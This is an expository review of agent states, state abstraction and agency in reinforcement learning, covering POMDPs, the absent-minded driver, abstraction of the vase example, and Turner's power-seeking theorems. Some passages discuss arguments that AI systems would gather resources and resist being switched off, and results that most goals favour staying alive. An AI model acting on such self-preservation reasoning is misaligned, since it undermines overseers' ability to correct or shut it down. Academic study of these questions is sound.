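"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. An EXPTIME-complete problem has an algorithm, but in the worst cases its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

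Fixing the amount of memory helps because a policy is then a finite list of probabilities. The designer then needs to know whether any such list satisfies certain polynomial equations and inequalities, which an algorithm can always determine in principle.

The limit on memory has to be a specific number. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that it is undecidable whether a policy can keep its long-run average reward above ½ with probability 1, even if the policy may use only finite memory. The number of memory states to try has no upper limit, so a search that has failed so far might still succeed with more states.

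These results are about methods that must work for every POMDP. A designer may still be able to solve a particular problem, and the maze takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But a designer who has written down a clear goal may have no general way to find out whether any policy can achieve it.

### When the agent state is not Markov

A practical agent often uses a state that predicts less well than its full history would. In the maze, for example, the probability that a left turn at the junction will earn the reward depends partly on the sign. With an observation window of ten, the robot's state at the junction no longer includes the sign, so that state doesn't determine the probability.

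If the agent state predicts as well as the full history, a fixed deterministic policy can do as well as any other. Sinha and Mahajan show that when the state predicts less well, a random policy may beat every deterministic one, as in the charger example, and a policy that changes over time may beat every fixed one.

Their example of the second possibility is an endless row of cells. In each cell, the agent has two actions. The right one gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the wrong one gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the first cell. The agent can see only the cell's colour, which is one of two, and cells of the same colour can require different actions.

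With two colours and two actions, there are four fixed deterministic policies. The best of them acts correctly in two cells, makes a mistake in the third and starts again, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth about 4.0. A policy that changes over time can be worth 10, the maximum. Nothing in this environment is random, so the designer can list the right action for each time step in advance, and the agent can follow the list without looking at the colours. The best fixed random policy that Sinha and Mahajan found by simulation was worth about as much as the best fixed deterministic one.

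The time-varying policy does better because the time tells the agent which cell it is in, information that its agent state lacks. With a clock, the robot can also solve the maze. If the sign points left, the robot sets off at once and reaches the junction at step 10. If the sign points right, it waits one step first and arrives at step 11. The rule is to turn left there at step 10 and right at step 11, so the robot can choose the correct turn from its arrival time without storing anything.

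A designer could also describe the clock as part of the agent state, and the policy would then no longer change over time. Either way, the agent needs access to a clock, and a policy that works with one may be useless without it.

Sinha and Mahajan also prove that if a policy may change over time, choosing actions at random can't improve the best achievable result. In the charger example, a robot with a clock can go left on odd steps and right on even ones, which gets it to the charger within two steps.

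An agent that forgets is in some ways like a team whose members cannot share everything they know, with a different member acting at each step on its own limited information. Sinha and Mahajan therefore borrow a method from the control of teams. A designer knows the environment's dynamics but sees none of the agent's observations. The designer works out the joint probabilities of environment states and agent states, and chooses in advance the rule the agent will follow at each step. This method finds the best time-varying policy for a given agent state.

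Sinha and Mahajan describe results showing that a policy based on an agent state can be almost optimal if that state predicts rewards and the next agent state almost as well as the history does.

### Learning what to remember

Someone worked out what the robot in the maze would need to remember. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted an agent to learn this from experience. They used reward machines, which can specify goals that depend on the past, to keep track of facts about the environment that the agent can't currently see.

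The idea was tested in three environments, each with three rooms off a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, and its moves fail 5 per cent of the time.

- In the cookie domain, pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the blue room or the green room. The agent earns 1 for each cookie it eats, and has to remember which room it has already checked.
- In the symbol domain, a symbol in the orange room, sometimes with an arrow, shows the agent which symbol to go to and in which room. It earns 1 for reaching the right one and −1 for a wrong one. This is a more complicated version of the maze.
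- In the 2-keys domain, there is coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time, so it has to keep track of where the keys are.

A machine that predicts rewards correctly may still be useless as memory. In the cookie domain, a machine with a single state can give 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise, but it records nothing about where the cookie is. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore looked for machines that help predict what the agent will see next. Four states are enough for this in the cookie domain. They stand for "no cookie", "a cookie in one of the two rooms", "a cookie in the green room" and "a cookie in the blue room".

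The method has four steps:

1. The designer provides detectors for important events, such as entering a room or eating a cookie.
2. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps and records which events occur.
3. A search program looks for a machine with at most ten states that narrows down, as far as possible, which events can come next.
4. The agent learns a policy that uses both its current observation and the state of the machine. If an event occurs that the machine had treated as impossible, the program looks for a better machine. If it finds one, the agent learns a new policy from scratch.

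The researchers compared this method with four standard deep-learning methods, three that used a recurrent neural network as memory and one that used a window of ten observations. All four also received the event detectors' output. They did better than acting at random but made little progress in any of the environments. The agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, the version that also used each experience to learn about other machine states did considerably better than the version that didn't. The comparison favoured the standard methods, since the graphs show their best result at each point but the median result for the new method. It doesn't show how the new method would compare with more recent kinds of memory, or how it would do without supplied detectors.

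The search also ignores how likely events are. In another of the researchers' examples, an invisible force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie. Pressing a button turns the force off. The agent can occasionally reach the cookie even with the force on, so pressing the button changes how likely events are but not which events are possible. The search may therefore fail to find that the agent should remember whether it has pressed the button.

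### The absent-minded driver

If several situations share an agent state, the agent also has to work out which of them it might be in, and its answer may depend on its own policy. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) illustrates how confusing this can be with a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, for a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one, and he isn't allowed notes or other memory aids.

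If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. If he can't choose at random, the best he can do is always continue, which gives 1. One bit of memory would give him 4.

Suppose first that the driver can't choose at random and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from continuing. He therefore wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and always knew that he would reach an exit. But if he leaves whenever he reaches an exit, he must be at the first one, where leaving is worth 0, so he should continue.

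The same thing happens if he can choose at random. With p = 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that he is now at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he considers a new value of p for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is then

3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p)

When the driver reaches an exit, he calculates an expected payoff of 1.6 if he keeps to his plan of continuing with probability 2/3, and 1.8 if he switches to 1/3. But calculated before he sets out, continuing with probability 1/3 at every exit has an expected payoff of only 1, compared with 4/3 for the original plan.

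Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. Their main argument, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote and dispute, is that the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He can't also decide what he does at the other exit. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given, and assume that he continues there with probability 2/3. His options are then:

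- Leave now: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6

The two are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. On this view, the earlier calculation was wrong because, in it, a decision at one exit changed his behaviour at both.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one reasonable way to think about the problem, but see no compelling reason to treat it as the only one. The driver will be in the same position at the next exit, so a change of mind now may be evidence of what he will do there. They also think that the paradox is strongest when the driver can't choose at random, and Aumann, Hart and Perry's reasoning doesn't remove it in that version. If he assumes he continues at the other exit, leaving now is still worth 2 and continuing is worth 1.

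Other authors blame different parts of the problem. Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that a well-formulated decision problem should never treat two successive decisions as the same situation. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the paradox to how the driver calculates the probability of being at the first exit. A similar disagreement arises over Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and remembers no earlier waking. Some philosophers say that the probability of heads when she wakes is one-third, and others say one-half. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for those who answer one-third.

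A designer choosing a policy for a forgetful agent is in the same position as the driver in the bar. The policy will apply in every situation that shares an agent state, so the designer should compare policies by their expected payoff over the whole trip, which favours p = 2/3. If the designer instead builds an agent that reconsiders at each exit, the result depends on how the agent reasons about its other decisions. If it assumes that any change will also apply at later exits, the only value of p it won't want to change is 4/9, with an expected payoff of about 1.19. This agent achieves less than one that keeps to the original plan, although both have the same goal and the same information.

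## When different situations count as the same state

The absent-minded driver treats two exits as the same because he can't tell them apart. Designers often merge situations on purpose to keep the state small. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't usually need to know the colour of the carpet. But a detail that is irrelevant to one goal may be essential to another. Once the state leaves it out, nobody can give the agent a goal that depends on it.

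### Merging states removes goals

A state abstraction is a rule φ that assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). It partitions the detailed states into groups, called cells, so that each state belongs to exactly one cell. If s₁ and s₂ are in the same cell, then φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), so any reward that depends only on φ(s) and the action must be the same in both states for the same action.

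Suppose a robot has to deliver a package in a house with a vase. The detailed state records whether the robot has delivered the package and whether the vase is intact, which makes four states. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them from best to worst without ties. Some rankings put delivery first and an intact vase second, some put an intact vase first, and some favour breaking it.

If the designer leaves the vase out of the state, only "delivered" and "not delivered" remain, and they can be ranked in two ways. With ties allowed, the number of rankings falls from 75 to 3. In every ranking, an intact vase and a broken one are equally good, so the owner can't give the robot any goal about the vase, including smashing it.

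The robot can still affect the vase. Suppose rushing delivers the package at once but knocks the vase over, while moving carefully leaves the vase alone and has a 50% chance of delivering at each step. With a reward of 1 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, rushing is worth 1 and moving carefully about 0.91, so the robot rushes. With the detailed state, a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the vase would be enough to make the robot move carefully.

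With only two states, the owner could instead put a penalty of 0.1 on rushing. This protects the vase as long as rushing is what breaks it. But the robot would keep moving carefully even after the vase was broken, and if someone moved the vase onto the careful route, the penalty would make the robot more likely to break it.

### What an abstraction preserves

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five kinds of abstraction by what two states must have in common before an agent may merge them. The same three researchers summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table runs from the finest kind to the coarsest:

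| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the merged states also best in the original problem? | Does Q-learning on the merged states find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
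| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last kind of abstraction can fail even though the best action is the same in all the states it merges. Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors, each leading to a room with a box. In both rooms the best action is to open the box. The left box holds ten coins and the right box is empty, but there is one coin in the right doorway. If the robot merges the two rooms, it values both boxes at the average, five coins. Going right then seems worth six coins and going left five, so the robot goes right and gets one coin instead of ten. The fourth kind of abstraction would keep the rooms apart, because opening the box has a different value in each.

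Walsh and colleagues compare three of the kinds of abstraction in a small grid world whose state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the values of all actions must therefore keep the colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, because changing it is never the best action. The coarsest kind keeps just one coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

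The finest kind is known as bisimulation, which *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s and s′ may share a cell only if, for every action a,

- r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and
- the probability of moving into each cell is the same from s as from s′.

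The second condition concerns only cells, so differences between detailed states within a cell don't count. If the robot is rewarded only for delivery, and broken pottery on the floor doesn't slow it down, then two situations that differ only in whether the vase is broken satisfy both conditions. The designer can therefore leave the vase out of the state even under this strict kind of abstraction. The abstraction preserves everything relevant to the current reward, but not necessarily everything an owner might later care about.

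### When the merged states are still Markov

Merging states can also make a fully visible world behave like one with hidden information. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with no randomness and four states, labeled here A, B₁, B₂ and C. Action 1 leads from A to B₁ and from C to B₂. Action 0 leads from B₁ back to A and from B₂ back to C.

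Merging B₁ and B₂ into a single state B makes a state that is not Markov. If the agent chooses its actions at random, action 0 in B leads to A half the time. But if the agent remembers that it has just come from A, it knows that action 0 will take it back there. As in the maze, one stored bit would fix this, but a longer observation window might not, because the agent can repeat action 1 and stay in B for any number of steps.

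Allen and colleagues call an abstraction Markov if the current abstract state contains everything the agent's past can reveal about which detailed state it is in. In symbols, where x is a detailed state and z the current abstract state,

P(x | z, earlier abstract states and actions) = P(x | z)

This requires more than the agent being able to predict the next abstract state. If every state were merged into one, that prediction would be trivial, but the agent's past would usually still reveal something about the detailed state.

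Leaving the vase out of the state passes the weaker test but fails the stricter one. Whether the robot will have delivered the package after its next action depends only on that action and whether it has already delivered the package, so the current state and action in the two-state version perfectly predict the next state. But if the robot has just rushed down the hallway, the vase must be broken, and the abstract state doesn't include this information.

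Two conditions together guarantee that an abstraction is Markov. First, two consecutive abstract states must give as much information about the agent's action as the detailed states would. Second, how often a state follows a given abstract state, divided by how often it occurs overall, must be the same for every detailed state in a cell as for the cell as a whole. The example with A, B and C meets the first condition, because only one action can produce each possible move between abstract states. It fails the second, because B₁ often follows A and B₂ never does.

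A training method based on these conditions needs no rewards. In one experiment, an agent moved at random around a six-by-six grid and saw only noisy images of its position. A neural network learned to turn these images into abstract states that could be used to guess which action came between two consecutive images and to tell real consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. A standard learning algorithm that was then given these states reached a goal as well as one given the agent's true coordinates. Training on the action-guessing task alone worked about equally well in this grid, although the four-state example shows that it can fail elsewhere.

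A method like this should keep the vase in the state if the robot can see it. A broken vase followed by an intact one never occurs in real experience, so the vase helps identify shuffled pairs. The robot would keep track of the vase without a reward for it, and its owner could later give it a goal about the vase.

### A state that suits one goal can hide another

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) describes an agent on a three-by-three grid that earns 1 when it enters the right-hand column. Moving right is the best action in every cell, so the agent can merge all nine cells into one state. If it weights the cells equally, moving right appears to earn ⅓ and every other move 0, so it learns to go right. If it instead merges only cells in the same column, it has three states and can also predict when the reward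 will come.

A second task moves the reward to a different column and adds a barrier in a new place. The agent now has to go left from some columns and right from others. It can learn to do this with the three column states, but not with the single state that was good enough for the first task.

The column states have the same weakness for other goals. They merge the rows, so an agent that uses them can't learn to go to the top row. The column states are useful for the second task because both tasks are about columns.

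An abstraction can also discard information about risk. In an example from *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one state leads to a reward of 0.5 at every step. Another leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 at every step or to no reward at all. The average reward is the same, so a representation that predicts average rewards can treat the two states as identical. An agent that only maximises expected reward loses nothing by this, but a cautious owner who prefers the steady reward could not express that preference once the states are merged.

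Some methods merge even more states by giving little weight to those the agent seldom visits. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on an endless chain of states always moves right, and the method can reduce the whole task to one state. This reduction is valid only for that policy. If the agent is still learning, its behaviour changes, and the distinctions it needs may change too.

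### States that are too fine

A designer could avoid all these problems by giving every situation its own state, but very fine states slow learning. They also make it harder to say what an agent's goal is, because every behaviour then counts as pursuing some goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point about utility functions over full histories. Take any agent with a fixed policy, and let h be its history and a its next action. Define

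U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that behaves differently scores less. Even a rock or a robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function. If "this agent maximises some utility function" is true of every possible agent, we can't use it to predict what a particular agent will do.

Shah was responding to the argument that a highly intelligent AI system won't make choices that waste its own resources, so it will act like a utility maximiser, and will therefore tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. The first step relies on results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which don't specify what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a whole history, the twitching robot maximises utility too. Shah accepts that people may build systems that pursue goals in a worrying way. But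 the theorem alone doesn't give us reason to expect this without facts about what people want to build or how they train it.

The argument applies to what an agent does, not to every preference it might have. Some preferences between lotteries, such as those of the agent with a variance penalty, fit no utility function, even one over full histories. We could therefore test the claim that an agent maximises expected utility if we knew how it would choose between all possible lotteries, but watching it in one environment doesn't tell us that.

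Defining utility over coarse world states is one way to give the claim more content. Suppose a robot pays $1 to swap a red watering can for a blue one, $1 to swap the blue one for a green one, and $1 to swap the green one for the original red one. It now has the same can and $3 less. If the state records only the can's colour and the amount of money, and more money is better when the colour is the same, no utility function over these states fits what the robot did. A utility function over histories can fit it, because the robot might like swapping cans.

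This restriction excludes reasonable goals about the past, such as watering a plant once a day. It also works only if the states are coarse enough. If the state included the time, a red can at noon and a red can at three o'clock would be different states, and the robot might prefer a red can at three by more than $3. We can call the robot inconsistent only if we also assume that the time shouldn't matter to it, which may be sensible.

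*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but proposes another restriction: a system is goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. This can be the best way because it saves effort, as when we predict a chess program's next move by asking what would help it win instead of working through its code by hand. It can also be best because it gives a shorter description. This isn't so for the twitching robot, since a program that predicts it only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the action with the highest utility would be much longer and predict no better.

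The plant robot that waters whenever the clock reads eight also fails this test, because its rule is shorter than any description of a goal it might have. A robot would be easier to predict by treating it as wanting the plant watered if it found another tap when its usual one ran dry and moved the pot when someone blocked its path.

Shah replies that the proposal is too broad. Many people without technical knowledge understand a laptop best by imagining that it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. The version based on effort does depend on who is making the prediction. The version based on program length depends less on this, because changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, but it is harder to use because nobody can search through all the programs that might predict a complicated system. One commenter on the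 essay objects that, to find out whether a proposed AI fits the definition, we may have to work out so much of its behaviour that we could simply check whether it would deceive us.

### Values in the way people divide possibilities

So far, we have treated the choice of states, which determines what goals are possible, as separate from the choice of goal, which determines which states get high values. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the two can't be fully separated for people, because part of what a person values lies in how they divide up the possibilities.

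The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer sees anything wrong with mixing meat and dairy, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still thinks of days as beginning at sunset. These divisions affect what she does, because asking "spicy or not?" might have led to a different lunch. Aronowitz says Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values, whereas most people would say she has secular values and some leftover habits of thought.

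The opposing view is that a person's values consist entirely of the rewards their mind assigns. Aronowitz argues against it in four steps:

1. The way people divide possibilities contains information about values that we couldn't work out from their current rewards.
2. This information isn't random. It has causes that make sense, such as a person's upbringing, language or earlier values.
3. If the divisions merely reflected current rewards, those rewards would explain them, and they don't.
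4. The best explanation is that the divisions are themselves part of what it is for a person to value something.

The evidence for the first two steps comes largely from psychology. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which fits the fact that French tends to use a new verb at that point. Aronowitz adds that redrawing their divisions whenever their values changed would be a lot of work for people, because they would have to translate everything they had learned into the new ones. So we should expect old divisions to outlast the values that produced them.

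The third step rejects what Aronowitz calls "mere reflection", the view that the divisions are evidence of a person's values but not part of them. Aronowitz accepts this view for some artificial agents. Suppose an engineer builds three robots for a garden maze, one to find the way out, one to trim the hedges and one to clear the paths. The engineer fixes each robot's reward first, then chooses the states that allow the best plans after subtracting the effort of using those states. The first robot gets a floor plan, the second the height of the hedges, and the third the weight of each obstacle. We could guess each robot's job from its states, but only because the reward determined them. In a person, culture and personal history also shape the divisions.

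The difficulty is in moving from the third step to the fourth. The experiment shows that people's divisions have sources other than their current rewards, but not that those sources are values. A French speaker can see a turn as the start of a new event without caring about turns. Aronowitz requires the divisions to place real limits on what a person could value, and Masha's seem to do so, but the experiment doesn't test for this. Aronowitz also knows of no study that has looked for a person's past values in their present divisions, so that part of the argument relies on more general evidence that memories update slowly.

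Another argument for the fourth step is that it changes how we can criticise people. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single-pane with double-pane ones, although he knows a visible coating matters much more. Suppose an uncoated window kills ten birds a year if it is single-pane and nine if it is double-pane, while a coated window kills two if it is single-pane and one if it is double-pane. Suppose also that a tenth of single-pane windows and a tenth of double-pane windows are coated. Choosing double-pane windows lowers the expected number of deaths per window from 9.2 to 8.2 a year. If he had compared coated windows with uncoated ones, he could have lowered it to 2 or less.

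On the reward view, Hamza fully values birds but has planned badly, so he should change how he divides the options. Aronowitz says that if he keeps overlooking the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about birds, and could become consistent by changing either his divisions or his explicit values. Zaid, by contrast, doesn't care about birds, but after spending a lot of time with a brother who does, he starts to divide the world as his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, while on the reward view he has only picked up an unhelpful habit.

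Aronowitz isn't sure that people will find this verdict about Zaid intuitive, but thinks it helps explain how someone could improve values that are already consistent. However, the same reasoning may count too many things as reasons. If Zaid's brother were a burglar and Zaid began to notice which houses had weak locks, he would have picked up a division that reflects the burglar's goals. It would be strange to say that this gave him even a slight reason to want to steal. Aronowitz could reply that the reason is very weak, or that it depends on where the division came from, but then whether Zaid has a reason, and how strong it is, would depend heavily on something besides the division.

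The argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a broad option is the average value of the detailed possibilities it covers, weighted by their probabilities, so dividing the possibilities differently never changes the option's value. An agent with unlimited time could compare every window in the shop, but Hamza has to start with a few broad options, and which ones he starts with affects what he buys.

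Suppose someone hands Masha a cheeseburger. If she hesitates, the reward view can explain this as her mind still assigning some value to the old rule. If she eats it happily, it is hard to see in what sense she still values keeping meat and dairy apart. Aronowitz's best reply is that people seldom choose from options that someone else has set. When she plans her own lunches, Masha may go for years without thinking of a cheeseburger, so she reliably avoids mixing meat and dairy in the behavioural sense.

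## Who or what decides what the state is

The plant owner changed which goals she could give her robot by adding one bit to its state. If people can describe an agent's states however they like, claims about its goals might depend on the description rather than the agent. One response is that the way an agent is built fixes its states, so people can't choose them. Another is that even whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it. One can also reverse the usual order and derive the states from the goal.

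### Counting end states

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proved results about which actions are best for most goals. These results support the idea that most agents would do well to stay alive, because survival leaves more outcomes possible. Critics objected that such results depend on an arbitrary choice of states.

Suppose an agent can go down, which leads to one end state, or right, which lets it reach any of three others. Once it enters an end state, it stays there forever. We pick a goal by drawing a reward for each state independently from the same distribution. If the discount factor is close to 1, the agent's return depends almost entirely on the reward in its end state. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best for ¾ of goals.

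Now suppose someone counts the end state below as nine states, which differ in some tiny detail and which the agent can choose between. Nine of the 12 end states are then below, so "down" is best for ¾ of goals.

A similar example is a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions always lead to different states. Suppose the student has two actions to choose from at each of ten steps, and the blog keeps recording the choices whatever happens. Each first action then leads to 512 of the 1,024 possible final states and is best for half of all goals, even if one of them is fatal.

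### The Pac-Man reply

Turner once accepted this objection but later came to think it was wrong. A program that learns to play Pac-Man receives its input in one format, such as game screens, and sends its actions in another. Turner calls these formats encodings. The encodings and the rules of the game together determine the states and how actions lead from one to another.

According to Turner, the number of states that count as getting caught by the red ghost depends on how many different inputs the program could receive after the ghost catches it. We can check this number, and anyone who claimed it was 5 googolplex (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) would be wrong. If the claim were true, a designer could write rewards that distinguish all these states, and most such rewards would favour getting caught immediately.

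Turner accepts the same conclusion about the blog. If an agent's state included a complete log of its actions, most of the goals definable over that state would give it no reason to stay alive. One critic found this absurd, because adding a small log that affects nothing else shouldn't change what most goals favour. Turner replies that the goals people give to agents seldom depend on such a log. In the first example, if the nine states below must all have the same reward, they count as one again, and "right" is best for ¾ of goals. The result therefore depends on which goals we consider likely as well as on the states.

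Another critic argued that Turner had only moved the arbitrary choice to the encodings. A designer could give the Pac-Man program just three possible inputs, "start", "caught" and "safe forever". Being caught and staying safe would then each lead to one end state, so neither would be better for most goals. Turner agrees that different designs produce different states. But the designer has to build one of them, and what the program receives is then a fact about the program. The plant owner can change the robot's pictures by hanging a clock in front of the camera, but not by describing them differently.

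This reply is most convincing when the agent's observations are Markov, as Turner assumes in the Pac-Man example. He thinks it also holds for POMDPs. But when part of the world is hidden, there may be several ways to describe that part, even though the encodings fix what the agent receives. Kosoy's instrumental states would remove some of this freedom by merging states that no experiment could tell apart.

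### One program, two boundaries

Turner's reply also assumes that we know where input enters the agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that there may be several equally good answers. Programs that learn video games often shrink each screen before a neural network processes it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives full screens. The program behaves the same either way, but the value of the best possible behaviour may differ, because a policy over full screens could use details that the small images lack.

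Jiang's simplest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart and estimates the reward as 0.5 in both. Both estimates are wrong if we draw the boundary so that A and B are different inputs. If we draw it so that they are the same input, there is a single situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. The learner earns 0.5 on average in either case, but a standard type of theorem guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 under the second description and only −0.5 under the first.

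The same problem affects the counting of end states. Suppose there are nine game-over screens that become identical when shrunk. There are nine end states if the agent's input is the full screen and one if it is the small image. With three end states on the other side, "down" is best for ¾ of goals with the full screen and ¼ with the small image, although the program is the same.

The input to the learned policy and the input to the reward calculation are both facts about the machine, so we have to specify which one a claim is about. Turner could choose the policy's input, which is sensible if we want to know which differences the program can respond to. But the designer may calculate rewards from the full screens, and then a goal can depend on details that the policy never receives.

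Jiang proposes to avoid the problem by stating assumptions and guarantees only in terms of the numbers the program computes and their averages over naturally occurring data. These are the same wherever we draw the boundary. In the example with A and B, the resulting guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent without choosing a reference frame, by which they mean a set of commitments about what to count as what. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each one depends on such a choice:

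- An agent has a boundary. We could draw a thermostat's boundary around its casing or include the heater it controls. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall is not the source of its own fall when a wrecking ball hits it. Whether a thermostat passes depends on which variables we put in our model of causes and effects.
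- An agent has a goal. But as with Shah's twitching robot, any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of doing just that. We need some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. A thermostat responds differently to cold and warm rooms, so in one sense it adapts. But it always follows the same rule, so in another sense it doesn't.

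The argument about the source of actions draws on Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, who define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It slides to the side it chooses 75 per cent of the time and to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

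0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse learns about this, it will start to choose left. It therefore counts as an agent.

A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by this definition. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is.

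*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that this method also requires researchers to choose which variables to label as "mechanisms", meaning variables that determine how other variables behave. One example is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. The method finds an agent in the mouse example with these labels but not without them, even though the causal model is essentially the same.

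Turner's reply starts from the agent's encodings, so it doesn't settle where the agent ends. The thermostat alone has one input, the temperature, but the thermostat together with its designers has many more, including whatever the designers know about the heater. Once we choose one of these systems, its inputs and outputs are facts, as Turner claims. The reply therefore holds for a given boundary, which may be all that someone building a Pac-Man program needs.

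### Testing a boundary by its predictions

Having to choose a frame doesn't by itself make the choice arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call it that. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, yet either measurement can be wrong. Some frames may also be more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a reason to prefer one, but leave the question open. Their argument is philosophical, without a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

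Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use prediction to test whether several agents can count as one. A simple description of a system is valid if it gives the same predictions as a more detailed one, including predictions about the effects of interventions. They apply this test to a learning system made up of a critic, which tries to predict the reward for each action, and an actor, which chooses actions the critic rates highly. Neither part is trying to maximise the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the whole system can validly be described as one agent that maximises it. The goal attributed to the system therefore depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn, even though both descriptions make correct predictions.

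Drawing an agent's boundary around a whole group can make predictions better or worse, depending on how the group makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country used median voting, the errors were 89 per cent smaller than if they had predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9 per cent larger.

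They also prove, under some technical conditions, that if none of a system's parts would change its rule in response to changes elsewhere, the parts can't together form an agent that would. So although we have to choose a frame, we can't apply the label "agent" wherever we like, at least if we want it to help us predict anything.

### Boundaries that don't need an observer

Reinforcement learning has standard models of environments, such as the MDP, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that it has no standard model of an agent and lists the agent's boundary among the open questions. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) look for an answer in the origin of life and argue that a system that maintains itself has a boundary whether or not anyone draws one.

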